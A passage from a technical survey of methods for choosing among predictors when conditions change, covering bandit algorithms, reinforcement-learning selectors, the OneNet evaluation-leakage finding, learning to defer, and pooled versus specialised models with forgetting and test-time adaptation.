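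The gear expert's training scores did not predict its failure. It agreed with the preferred actions in 78% of training pairs, compared with 66% for the successful torso-weight experts. Prediction errors revealed the wrong module in MOSAIC, but they could not have revealed this failure, because Zhao's experts produce corrections to an action, not forecasts that can be compared with an outcome. The only way to tell whether such an expert helps is to use it and observe the return.

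## Bandit and reinforcement-learning selection

A selector that can judge a predictor only by using it faces a *multi-armed bandit* problem. The name refers to a gambler who chooses among slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine played. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) studied this problem in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* without statistical assumptions about how the machines pay out. Choosing among predictors becomes a bandit problem when running all of them costs too much, as with language models billed by the amount of text they generate, or when the choice affects what happens next.

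Where neither condition holds, a bandit method discards available information. Wei, Hong and Lu proved in *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* that bandit regret must grow with the length of the run even if the number of regime changes, the total drift and the total noise are all bounded. Under full feedback, regret can stay constant if the number of changes and the total noise are bounded.

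Scoring a few predictors per round instead of one closes much of the regret gap between bandit and full feedback. *UCB-Type Algorithm for Budget-Constrained Expert Learning* (Latypov, Suvorikova et al., 2026) cites a result for a learner that can score $M$ of $N$ predictors in each of $T$ rounds. The smallest regret it can guarantee is of the order of $\sqrt{NT/M}$ or $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, whichever is larger. With ten predictors and 10,000 rounds, scoring two predictors per round instead of one lowers the first expression from 316 to 224. Scoring five lowers it to 141, which is below the full-feedback value of 152 given by the second expression. A system that can run half its predictors therefore gains little in this guarantee by running the rest.

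### Exp3 and Exp3.S

Exponential weights needs the loss of every predictor, and under bandit feedback most of the losses are missing. The usual substitute is an *importance-weighted estimate*. If the selector uses predictor $i$ with probability $p_{i,t}$, it sets

$$\hat\ell_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\ell_{i,t}/p_{i,t} & \text{if } I_t=i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a predictor has a loss of 0.5 and the selector uses it in a fifth of the rounds, the estimate is 2.5 in those rounds and 0 in the others, so it averages to the true loss of 0.5. But the estimate is noisy, because the mean of its square is $\ell_{i,t}^2/p_{i,t}$, which grows as the probability of choosing the predictor shrinks.

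Exp3 draws a predictor with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta\hat\ell_{i,t}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\hat\ell_{i,t}$ is the estimated loss of predictor $i$ in round $t$. With $N$ predictors, $T$ rounds, losses between 0 and 1, and $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln N/(NT)}$, its expected regret against the best single predictor is at most $\sqrt{2NT\ln N}$. For ten predictors and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 679, compared with 107 for exponential weights under full feedback.

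Exp3 also inherits the slow recovery of exponential weights after a long stay in one regime. Auer and colleagues' variant Exp3.S adds two safeguards. Written for rewards $r=1-\ell$, with $\hat r$ the importance-weighted reward, it is

$$w_{i,t+1}=w_{i,t}\,e^{\gamma\hat r_{i,t}/N}+\frac{e\,\alpha}{N}\sum_j w_{j,t},\qquad p_{i,t}=(1-\gamma)\frac{w_{i,t}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}}+\frac{\gamma}{N}.$$

The added term in the first formula gives every predictor an equal portion of the total weight, as fixed share does. The term $\gamma/N$ in the second formula keeps the selector trying every predictor, however small its weight.

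Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, give its bound against the best sequence of predictors with $k$ changes as

$$2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{NT\,(k\ln(NT)+e)},$$

provided that the user knows $k$ and tunes $\gamma$ to it. With five predictors, 10,000 rounds and four changes, the bound is about 3,980, and the matching $\gamma$ is 0.12, so the selector chooses at random in 12% of rounds. Fixed share with full feedback has a bound of about 460 on the same problem. Both figures are worst cases, and real losses are usually lower.

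### Upper-confidence rules with a short memory

Upper-confidence rules explore without drawing at random. In each round they use the predictor with the lowest optimistic loss estimate, which is its average loss minus a margin. The margin is wider for predictors with few scores, so a rarely used predictor is eventually tried again. The standard rule, UCB-1, averages all past scores, so it relies on outdated ones after a regime change.

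Garivier and Moulines proposed averaging over the last $\tau$ rounds only. For losses between 0 and 1, the rule uses

$$I_t=\arg\min_i\left[\bar\ell_i(\tau)-\sqrt{\frac{\xi\,\ln\min(t,\tau)}{n_i(\tau)}}\,\right],$$

where $n_i(\tau)$ counts how often the selector used predictor $i$ in that window, $\bar\ell_i(\tau)$ is its average loss on those occasions, and $\xi$ is a constant. Their simulations set $\xi=1/2$. The alternative, which Kocsis and Szepesvári had suggested earlier, applies a discount factor $\lambda$ to old scores, both in the average and in the count, and uses a margin twice as wide.

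A short window lets the selector adapt quickly but makes it explore a great deal. Suppose one predictor has an average loss of 0.3 and four others have 0.6. With a window of 100 rounds, the predictors' optimistic loss estimates are equal when the selector uses each worse predictor about 9.5 times per window, so those four take up 38% of rounds. With a window of 1,000 rounds, they take up about 11%.

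Exploration contributes a term of order $T\ln\tau/\tau$ to the regret bound, and outdated scores can add regret for up to $\tau$ rounds after each of the $k$ changes. The best window is of order $\sqrt{T\ln T/k}$, which gives a regret of order $\sqrt{kT\ln T}$. Discounting gives a slightly worse regret of order $\sqrt{kT}\,\ln T$. These rates are close to the best possible, because Garivier and Moulines also proved that no rule can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt T$ when changes may occur.

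Their proof shows why rules that work well in stable conditions fail in changing ones. Without changes, UCB-1 has regret of order $\ln T$ because it rarely tries an inferior predictor. Such a rule can miss a long period in which that predictor has become the best, so in some changing problem its regret is at least of order $T/\ln T$, nearly proportional to the length of the run.

Garivier and Moulines simulated three options over 10,000 rounds. The options paid out with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, except that the third rose to 0.9 between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. UCB-1 reacted quickly to the rise because it had tried the third option so seldom that that option's margin was still wide. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the first option. If we ignore the margins, 2,000 payouts averaging 0.9 need another 8,000 averaging 0.4 before the overall average drops to 0.5. The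 windowed and discounted rules lost far fewer rounds after the changes than UCB-1 or Exp3.S. However, Garivier and Moulines had tuned these rules and Exp3.S to the length of the run and the number of changes, which a user would seldom know.

In a second simulation, one option's payout rose and fell smoothly, and the two short-memory rules again had the lowest regret. Wei and Srivastava (2021) confirmed the pattern in theory in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*. They showed that resetting the rule at intervals, using a sliding window and discounting older rewards all achieve the smallest possible order of worst-case regret for any kind of change, as long as the total size of the changes is limited.

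### The price of exploration

With five predictors and 5% of rounds spent on exploration, each of the four idle predictors gets 1.25% of the rounds, or about one trial every 80 rounds. The selector observes the current predictor's errors in the other 95% of rounds, so it can quickly detect if that predictor gets worse. If an idle predictor improves while the current one stays the same, the selector can't detect the improvement until the idle predictor's next trial.

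The cost is easy to estimate if every wrong choice adds 4 to the squared error, as in the running example with $d=2$. Exploring in a share $g$ of rounds adds $4g$ per round. An improved predictor waits $4/g$ rounds on average for its next trial, and each of those rounds adds 4, so the wait costs $16/g$. If such a change happens once every $L$ rounds, the total per round is

$$4g+\frac{16}{gL}.$$

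For $L=1{,}000$ and $g=0.05$, the total is $0.20+0.32=0.52$. The best $g$ is $2/\sqrt L$, or 6.3%, which lowers the total only to 0.51. Over $T$ rounds with $k$ changes, the minimum is $16\sqrt{kT}$, which grows at the same rate as the regret bounds above. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the selector can recognise the improvement from a single trial. Under full feedback with two predictors, fixed share added about 9 per change, or roughly 0.01 per round with one change every 1,000 rounds.

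Less exploration is needed when using one predictor also provides information about the others. In Sharma, Sen and colleagues' *Bandits with Stochastic Experts* (2024), the predictors are trained recommendation systems that an advertising agency has kept from past campaigns. Each system chooses adverts at random, with probabilities that depend on the user. If the system in use shows an advert with probability 0.5 and another would have shown it with probability 0.25, a click counts as half a click in the other's record. This correction gives the right average for a system that the agency did not run. The ratio of the two probabilities can become very large when the system in use rarely shows an advert, so the method drops extreme ratios, which introduces a small bias.

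With $N$ experts and $E$ episodes, the main part of the regret bound is of order $E(N+1)$ and does not grow with the length of an episode. However, the agency knows when each campaign starts, so the method doesn't have to detect changes. The method also requires every system to give every advert some chance of being shown.

### Predictors that are still learning

Exploration becomes harder if the predictors in the bank are still learning, because those that are rarely selected get little training data. A predictor that learns slowly but would eventually be the best may perform poorly because the selector has hardly used it.

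*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (2016) introduced CORRAL for this situation. A master algorithm chooses among base learners as follows:

1. Each base learner sees the input and proposes a decision.
2. The master draws one learner from its current probabilities, carries out that learner's decision and observes the loss.
3. The chosen learner receives the loss divided by its probability, and the others receive a loss of zero.
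4. The master updates its probabilities from the same estimates and mixes in a probability of $1/T$ spread evenly over the learners.
5. If a learner's probability has fallen below a threshold, the master halves that probability to set a new threshold and raises the learning rate for that learner by a factor of $e^{1/\ln T}$, about 1.11 for 10,000 rounds.

In step 4 the master uses a *log barrier*, a penalty that grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. The new probabilities satisfy

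$$\frac1{p_{i,t+1}}=\frac1{p_{i,t}}+\eta_i\left(\hat\ell_{i,t}-c_t\right),$$

where the constant $c_t$ makes them add up to one. Consider a learner with probability 0.05 that suffers a loss of 1, with a learning rate of 0.1. Exp3 would multiply its weight by $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. The log barrier divides its probability by at most 1.1, so one bad result from a learner that has had little practice does not remove it. Step 5 then lets a neglected learner regain probability faster if it starts to do well.

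Later methods balance the learners by their expected rate of improvement. *Dynamic balancing* uses a known regret rate for each learner to divide the rounds so that no learner's regret bound grows much larger than the others'. Latypov and colleagues describe a successor that estimates these rates from the data. Both methods update only one learner per round.

Latypov and colleagues' own method, M-LCB, updates up to $M$ of the $N$ learners in each round. It trains the learners that could plausibly still reach the lowest loss, and forecasts with whichever of those has the lowest pessimistic estimate of its loss. Suppose a learner's regret after $n$ updates is at most $\sqrt n$, so that its average loss can exceed its eventual level by up to $1/\sqrt n$. Ignoring the margins for noise, a learner with an average loss of 0.30 after 25 updates could still reach 0.10, while one with 0.20 after 400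 updates could only reach 0.15. M-LCB would prioritise training the first learner but, if it trained both, would forecast with the second.

For learners of this kind, the regret is of order $\sqrt{NT/M}$, up to logarithms, so training five of ten learners instead of one cuts it by a factor of about 2.2. The guarantee assumes that the distribution of outcomes never changes. M-LCB also guards against erratic learners by averaging a learner's past forecasting rules or drawing one at random, which would mix regimes if the distribution changed.

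### Reinforcement learning and planning

Bandit rules choose with an eye to what they will learn about each predictor, but they assume that the choice has no other effect on later rounds. Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. The *state* $s$ contains what the selector knows before choosing, typically the recent errors and the predictor now in use. The *action* $a$ is the predictor to use next. The *reward* $r$ is the negative of the resulting loss, minus any charge for switching. Q-learning updates its estimate $Q(s,a)$ of an action's long-run value after every step:

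$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\kappa\left[r+\beta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\kappa$ is a step size, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With $\beta=0$, only the next loss counts.

Planning matters when the choice of predictor affects later data. It doesn't help in pure forecasting with full feedback and no switching penalty, because the next errors are the same whichever forecast was used. It can help a shop that orders stock according to its forecast and observes only its sales. Suppose predictor A suits low demand and predictor B suits high demand. If the shop follows A, it sells out under either regime, so sales can't show which regime is active. If it follows B, it can tell within one day from whether any stock is left unsold.

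Suppose the shop gives the low-demand regime a probability of 70%, a wrong choice adds a loss of 4, and the regime will last another 20 days. Following A adds an expected loss of 1.2 per day and following B adds 2.8, so a selector that looks only one day ahead always follows A and adds an expected loss of 24 over the period. Following B once adds an expected loss of 2.8, after which the shop knows the regime and has no further added loss. Following B on the first day is therefore better whenever at least three days remain.

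The disadvantage of learned selectors is that they need to train on many regime changes to learn how to respond to one. A record of 10,000 steps with four changes contains only four examples, so training usually has to rely on simulated changes or on records from many similar series.

### OneNet and forecasts that learned from the future

*OneNet* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known forecasting method labelled as reinforcement learning. It combines two neural forecasters that keep learning while in use. One models how each variable changes over time, and the other how the variables move together. Neither was consistently better in the paper's tests, so *OneNet* adjusts their weights online.

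They started from exponential weights and wanted to cure its slow recovery after a change. Restarting the weights every $K$ steps gives a tighter regret bound over short intervals, but the best $K$ is unknown and each restart discards the long-term record. OneNet therefore keeps the exponential weights $w$ and adds a short-term correction $b$ from a small neural network. The network's input is the previous step's weighted forecasts and the actual outcome. The final weight of forecaster $i$ is

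$$\tilde w_i=\frac{w_i+b_i}{\sum_j (w_j+b_j)}.$$

Zhang and colleagues took the design from a method that recasts reinforcement learning as supervised learning. They trained the network directly to reduce the error of the combined forecast. Both forecasters run at every step, so OneNet has full feedback, and it neither explores nor plans. Its selector is closer to a learned version of fixed share than to a bandit.

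Over four datasets, Zhang and colleagues reported an average squared error 53.1% lower than that of the best earlier method. Like earlier tests, theirs was flawed because it scored the model partly on outcomes it had already learned from. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, give the example of a four-step forecast. At time 11 the model is scored on its forecast for times 8 to 11 and then learns from those four outcomes. At time 12 it is scored on times 9 to 12, although it has already learned from three of them. With a 48-step horizon, it has already learned from 47 of the 48 outcomes. In real use, the outcomes for the whole horizon arrive only after the horizon has passed.

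Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect by comparing models updated immediately with the last forecast's outcomes to the same models updated after the proper delay. PatchTST is a standard Transformer-based forecaster. The table gives the mean squared error on ETTh2, a dataset of hourly oil temperature and power loads from an electricity transformer.

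| Model and horizon | Outcomes at once | Outcomes after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| OneNet, 24 steps | 0.532 | 2.965 |
| OneNet, 48 steps | 0.609 | 4.892 |
| OneNet, 96 steps | 0.993 | 8.257 |
| PatchTST, 24 steps | 1.664 | 2.092 |
| PatchTST, 48 steps | 2.596 | 3.434 |
| PatchTST, 96 steps | 4.367 | 5.770 |

The value of 0.609 matches the one in the OneNet paper, so the comparison reproduces the original result before removing the leak. Removing the leak, which had let OneNet learn from future data, reversed the ranking of the three models tested, and PatchTST replaced OneNet as the model with the lowest errors. Zhao and Shen attribute OneNet's fall to its many parameters, which make it easy to overfit the latest sample. Their test changed the updates to both the forecasters and the weights, so it does not show how much of the increase in error came from the selector.

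Updating a model after a delay can even increase its forecast error. Lau and colleagues tested DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, on the same dataset. For forecasts one step ahead, which involve no delay, updating lowered the error from 0.470 to 0.386. For forecasts 24 steps ahead, updating after the delay raised the error from 2.269 to 3.038.

Later work has adopted the correction. In *Unmix Drift* (2026), the model learns from a forecast only after its full target has been observed, one horizon later, and all the methods compared get the same number of updates. The weighting scheme is also still in use. *Adaptive dual-domain fusion for online time series forecasting with offline knowledge* (2026) again combines exponential weights with a correction from offline reinforcement learning, and reports a mean squared error 19.6% lower on average than that of earlier methods.

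### Paying for forecasts

*Learning to defer* is the problem of deciding whether a system should use its own prediction or hand the case to an outside expert. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to forecasting under changing regimes. In each round, the system either issues its own forecast or takes a penalty to consult one expert and issues that expert's forecast. It sees the outcome either way, but never the forecasts of experts it did not consult.

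The method fits a *switching state-space model* to an archive of every expert's forecasts and the outcomes. In this model, hidden quantities evolve under rules that depend on a hidden regime. Some of these quantities are shared by all experts and the outcome, and others are specific to each expert. When the system is running, the Interacting Multiple Model method updates the regime probabilities and hidden quantities from the outcome and the one forecast the system obtained.

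The model predicts the cost of each expert before the system buys anything. If $H$ is the expert's forecast and $Y$ the outcome, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E(H-Y)^2=(\mathbb EH-\mathbb EY)^2+\mathrm{Var}(H)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(H,Y).$$

The last term lowers the expected error of an expert whose forecasts move with the outcome. If all variances are 1, an expert that is off by 0.5 on average but has a covariance of 0.9 with the outcome has an expected error of 0.45. An unbiased expert whose forecasts are unrelated to the outcome has an expected error of 2. The system adds the fees to these errors and picks the option with the lowest total.

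Buying one expert's forecast also updates the estimates for the other experts. Within a regime, if two experts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 given what the system already knows, seeing one reduces the predictive variance of the other by 64%. Montreuil and colleagues' method therefore doesn't need deliberate exploration. They prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds if at least one fitted model is accurate and either the archive or the live outcomes contain enough information to distinguish the costs.

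The method was compared with eight bandit rules on three real datasets, each with four experts. LinUCB is an upper-confidence rule that predicts each option's cost from the current input. The table gives the average squared error plus fees, on a transformed scale.

| Method | Delhi | Jena | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching state-space model | 0.954 | 2.502 | 2.321 |
| Best of the eight bandit rules | 0.966 | 2.768 | 2.360 |
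| LinUCB | 0.966 | 2.814 | 2.394 |
| LinUCB with discounting | 1.127 | 2.899 | 2.382 |
| LinUCB with a change detector (CUSUM) | 0.981 | 3.030 | 2.458 |

The gain is clear on Jena, at 9.6%, and small on Delhi and Melbourne. Discounting and change detection mostly made LinUCB worse, which suggests that the extra exploration or lost data hurt more than the faster adaptation helped. On Delhi, where the consultation fee was 0.22, the system consulted an expert in only 8 of 472 rounds. On Jena and Melbourne, consultation was free and the system always used an expert, so the gain came from choosing the right one. When Montreuil and colleagues raised the fee on Jena, the share of rounds with a consultation fell from 100% to 60.6% at a fee of 0.8 and to zero at 6.4.

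Adding exploration to the same model raised its cost on Jena to 2.766, almost the same as that of the best bandit rule, so most of its advantage there depends on not having to explore. In simulated data with switching regimes, keeping the switching model among the candidates cut the cost by 43%. In simulated data with one regime, it raised the cost slightly, from 0.114 to 0.116. The model's parameters are fitted on the archive and then stay fixed, so the method cannot relearn how the experts relate to one another if a new regime changes those relationships.

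Choosing among language models involves similar fees, but there is usually no record of different models' answers to the same requests. Huang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Online LLM Selection via Constrained Bandits with Time-Varying Demand*, consider a service that picks one model at the start of each time slot for all requests in that slot, then observes only that model's accuracy, delay and cost. Once total spending reaches a hard limit, the service can no longer use any model. A set share of requests should also finish before a deadline, although occasional failures are acceptable.

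Their algorithm, COPAC-UCB, uses the upper confidence bound on each model's accuracy and punctuality and the lower bound on its cost. It attaches a penalty to each constraint and raises it when the constraint is at risk, so expensive models score lower as the budget runs down. It also uses a demand forecast to pace its spending. Huang and colleagues prove that both the regret and the shortfall in punctuality grow more slowly than the number of rounds, and in simulations the algorithm earned more reward within the budget than its competitors. The analysis assumes that only demand changes over time and that each model's average accuracy stays the same, so the guarantee does not cover a shift that makes a different model the best.

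### Buying labels

Sometimes all the predictors are quick to run, but finding the correct answer takes much more effort. For example, several image classifiers can label a picture in a fraction of a second, but a person has to supply the correct label. Each correct label can be used to score every classifier, so the selector has to decide which pictures the person should label. This problem is called *active model selection*.

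Model Picker, which Karimi and colleagues published in 2021, buys labels mainly where the classifiers disagree. If they all give the same answer, the label would add the same loss to each of them and leave the ranking unchanged. Otherwise the method considers each possible label $c$ and adds up the weights of the classifiers that would be wrong if $c$ were correct. Call this sum $u(c)$. It buys the label with probability

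$$q=\max_c\;u(c)\,\bigl(1-u(c)\bigr),$$

or with a small minimum probability if that is higher. It then divides each loss by $q$ and updates the weights exponentially, so the estimates stay right on average, as in Exp3.

Suppose three classifiers have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first answers "cat" and the other two answer "dog". The wrong classifiers have a total weight of 0.4 if the picture shows a cat and 0.6 if it shows a dog. In both cases $q$ is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the method buys about one label in four for such pictures. If the first classifier's weight rises to 0.98, $q$ falls to about 0.02, or one label in 50. Buying fewer labels saves money while the regime lasts, but it slows the response to a change for the same reason that rare trials do in a bandit. The method's contextual successor, CAMS, gives weights to rules that choose a classifier from the input, so it can favour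 one classifier for animals and another for vehicles. It uses the disagreement under those input-dependent weights to decide when to buy a label.

*Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (Ghari, Peters and colleagues at Apple, 2026) applies the idea to automatic evaluators, which predict the rating a person would give to a text or an image. A small specialised model rates every case, and a large general model rates only some of them. The system combines the two ratings linearly and uses occasional human ratings, within a fixed budget, to update the weights without retraining either model. Ghari and colleagues expect the large model to hold up better on unfamiliar inputs and the small one to be better calibrated on the task it was trained for. They prove that the regret against the best fixed combination grows more slowly than the number of cases. A fixed combination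 is a weak benchmark if the inputs alternate between familiar and unfamiliar, since the best weights would then change each time.

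## Adapting one predictor instead of keeping a bank

Every selector described so far loses some accuracy by choosing late, choosing wrongly or exploring. *Pooled training*, which fits a single predictor to data from all regimes together, avoids these losses because it needs no selector. It can also learn more from the same data. If temperature affects electricity demand in much the same way on working days and holidays, a pooled model can estimate that effect from all the days, while each predictor in a bank uses only its own share of the data.

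A single model can adapt to a new regime in three ways. *Fine-tuning* continues its training on labelled data from the new regime. *Test-time adaptation* updates the weights without labels while the model is in use, often by making its predictions more confident. *Adaptation from context* leaves the weights unchanged and adds recent observations to the input. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) gives the example of large language models, which change their behaviour in response to a few demonstrations in the prompt.

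In the running example, a pooled model with no information about the regime does best by forecasting halfway between A and B, which adds $d^2/4$ to the squared error at every step. With $d=2$ and regimes of 100 steps, the total is 100 per regime, compared with about 9 for fixed share over the bank. A pooled model that also sees recent outcomes can do much better, but the best forecast it can make from them is the average of A's and B's forecasts weighted by responsibility, which a well-tuned selector already computes. The model therefore has to learn the selector's computation from examples of regime changes.

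### Pooled and specialised models on the same data

Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Ranking*, compared pooled training (one model for all series) with separate training (one model per group) on 31,213 series of daily retail sales, each 89 days long. They grouped the series by share of days without sales, skewness and variability. The imbalance score in the table measures how far the bias in different groups departs from the overall bias. The overall error is the sum of absolute errors divided by total sales.

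| Model and training loss | Imbalance, pooled | Imbalance, separate | Overall error, pooled | Overall error, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, squared error | 0.243 | 0.041 | 46.8% | 46.2% |
| Boosted trees, absolute error | 0.675 | 0.899 | 42.7% | 42.6% |
| Transformer, squared error | 0.335 | 0.140 | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Transformer, absolute error | 0.914 | 0.863 | 44.8% | 44.9% |

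Separate training removed most of the imbalance when the loss was squared error, and 91% of it for boosted trees with the Tweedie loss, which suits data with many zeros. Separate training hardly changed the overall absolute error, although the mean squared error of both squared-error models fell by about 7%. It did not fix models trained on absolute error, because they forecast the median, which lies well below the mean when sales are sparse and uneven. The regimes here are types of series, not periods, so each series goes to the right model without switching, and a bank that also had to infer its regimes would gain less.

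This agrees with the theory, summarised in *The cost of ensembling* (2025), that one model fitted to many series can be less complex than separate models and just as accurate, even if the series are not similar.

The gap is larger in robot control. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) trained one policy for 12 humanoid robots and a specialist for each. The general policy reached about 85% of the specialists' return. After fine-tuning on each robot, it exceeded the specialists by about 10% and learned faster than a policy trained from scratch. Pooled training was the better starting point, but fine-tuning still produced 12 policies, one per robot. The result therefore supports keeping a bank whose members share their early training.

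*Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) tested legged robots that could not see the ground, on 1,681 combinations of forward and turning speed. Terrain-specialised policies followed a wider range of these speed commands than the general policy. The difference was greatest on oily ground, where the legs slip and the robot has to move differently, and below 5% on ordinary flat ground.

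*Acrobotics* (2025) uses one general policy for four-legged robots on obstacle courses, so the designer doesn't have to write switching rules. According to the paper, such policies tend to be less stable and more sensitive to design choices. In *Keeping Jerk in Check*, a single policy distilled from the specialists did worse on the mixed course than switching outright between them.

The results were closer in the GEMINUS driving experiments described earlier. The five specialists with their gate completed only three more routes than the single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the full system's gain came from the sixth expert, trained on all the data, so the pooled model was most useful as a member of the bank.

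The best way to reuse a model also depends on the shift. Dong, Zhao and Lu (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift*, compared applying a trained model unchanged, fine-tuning it, and training a new one on the target data alone, and found that none was best throughout. Their method joins the candidates' internal features or predictions into one long input and fits a simple regularised model to it, using labelled target data. On image recognition and on predicting deaths in intensive care, it matched or beat the best single candidate, with the largest gains where no candidate was reliable. The method has a guarantee only for the data used for fitting, and it needs enough labels from the new regime to fit the combination.

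### Forgetting

The main argument for a bank is that a model that keeps updating loses what it learned about earlier regimes. Suppose a single predictor in the running example forecasts A's value plus an offset, and after each outcome moves the offset by a fraction $\kappa$ of its error. For regimes of $L$ steps, long enough for the offset to settle, the expected extra squared error per regime is

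$$\frac{d^2}{\kappa(2-\kappa)}+\frac{L\,\kappa}{2-\kappa}.$$

The first term is the loss from relearning the offset after a change, and the second is the loss from noise that the updates add to the offset estimate. With $d=2$ and $L=100$, the best $\kappa$ is about 0.18 and the total is 22, more than twice the loss of fixed share. The predictor doesn't store past offsets, so relearning one adds as much loss at the hundredth return as at the first. However, it doesn't need to know $d$ in advance.

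Neural networks forget in a similar way. For example, fine-tuning made Zhao's walking controller worse under normal conditions. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) gives the example of a car that adapts to night driving, resets its model during the day, and then has to adapt again the next night.

Updating without labels adds the risk of *collapse*. The model trains on its own predictions, so its mistakes reinforce themselves until it assigns every input to a few classes. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) introduced a test for this in which the same conditions recur. Some methods prevent collapse by periodically restoring the original weights, which also discards anything useful the model has learned.

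*ReservoirTTA* (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) uses a bank instead. It groups incoming images by visual style and adapts a separate copy of the model to each group. Vray and colleagues argue that this limits forgetting and stops one condition from interfering with another. They found that the variance of the weights grows linearly with time in a single model without safeguards.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compares this bank with improved versions of a single model. The paper's own method measures how concentrated the predictions are on a few classes. When the concentration rises above its running average, the method resets only the layers nearest the output, where corruption tends to begin, and it resets more of them when the concentration is higher. A penalty then pulls the weights that mattered most in earlier conditions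 back towards their accumulated values.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on corrupted images. In the first three columns, one corruption fades out as the next fades in. In the last column, four severe corruptions repeat 20 times. ROID is an existing method that adapts a single model and blends it with the original weights.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
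| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 38.0 |
| ROID with full resets at fixed intervals | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 | 37.2 |
| ROID with the ReservoirTTA bank | 50.9 | 40.9 | 13.7 | 36.8 |
| ROID with selective resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 | 41.6 |

The bank did worst of the four adaptive methods on the repeating corruptions, the setting that should suit it best. On the first pass it scored 31.5%, compared with 35.3% for plain ROID, perhaps because each copy had fewer images to learn from. By the twentieth pass it had reached 37.1%, compared with 38.0% for ROID and 43.0% for selective resets.

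The bank compares better when added to other starting methods. Added to EATA, another adaptation method, it beat selective resets on the easy and medium streams. Added to ETA, which has no protection against collapse, it raised accuracy on the medium stream from 19.0% to 42.0%, but on the hard stream only from 0.3% to 1.2%. A bank can therefore reduce interference between conditions, but its members still collapse if their updates are unsound. Lim and colleagues tuned their method on a small sample of the hard stream, where its lead is largest, so that lead may be somewhat inflated.

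Storing earlier adaptations can still help. *IMSE* (2026) split each of the standard image corruptions into ten sets of 5,000 images and presented them in ten rounds. Its retrieval-based method stayed accurate in every round and outperformed earlier methods.

### Protecting old behaviour in one model

Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2024), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, try to prevent forgetting without a bank. Their method, *locally constrained policy optimisation* (LCPO), assumes that the agent can observe the context that changes, such as the wind or the load on a server. Each update works as follows:

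1. The agent collects a batch of new experience, $B_r$.
2. From a stored sample of past experience, it picks the cases whose context is far from that of the new batch. Call this set $S$.
3. It changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ to improve the return on the new batch, while limiting how much the policy's choices change on $S$.

With $\theta_0$ for the parameters before the update, step 3 solves

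$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L(\theta;B_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta_0,\theta;S)\le c,$$

where $\mathcal L$ falls as the return rises and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. The constraint refers to the policy's current behaviour in old contexts, not to the actions it took at the time, which may have been poor because it was still learning.

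In a small grid world, for example, the shortest path crosses the centre square, which sometimes contains a trap. A2C, an ordinary learning algorithm, learned the short path, forgot it during the 12,000 training rounds when the trap was active, and then took about 2,000 rounds to relearn it. LCPO returned to the short path almost immediately.

Hamadanian and colleagues also tested LCPO on reducing delays from slow servers, using recorded traffic from a company's web cluster. The table gives the delay of the slowest requests, so lower is better. The competing method that keeps a bank fits models of the environment and starts a new policy whenever the current model predicts badly.

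| Method | Workload 1 | Workload 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LCPO, strictest setting | 1,048 | 586 |
| Bank with change detection | 1,701 | 678 |
| A2C, no protection | 1,716 | 604 |
| Best policy trained offline on all contexts | 984 | 509 |

LCPO came within 7% of the offline policy on the first workload and 15% on the second. On the second it barely improved on A2C, so forgetting was probably not the main problem there. The bank struggled because the context varied without clear boundaries, and deciding where one regime ends is harder than deciding whether two contexts are far apart. In the simulated control tasks, it created between three and seven policies depending only on the random seed. On one smoothly varying context, a slight increase in the detector's sensitivity led to 34 detected changes.

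In the simulated tasks, LCPO needed to store as few as 500 cases from runs of 8 to 20 million. But a model of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity, and LCPO requires an observed context, which the French lockdown forecasts lacked.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) protects old behaviour by testing each update before keeping it. The method adapts a language model that chooses among fixed options, mixing in stored examples from earlier regimes. It keeps the new version only if accuracy improves significantly on held-out data from the new regime and falls by no more than 5 percentage points on the old ones. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, accuracy reached 70.5%, and the method beat all the standard methods for reducing forgetting in every run. On a model with 4 billion parameters, its accuracy was 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than that of the standard methods, because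 the test rejected useful updates. Most of the gain on the small model came from the stored examples and from penalties on changing old answers, while the test mainly blocked useless updates.

### Copies trained on different lengths of history

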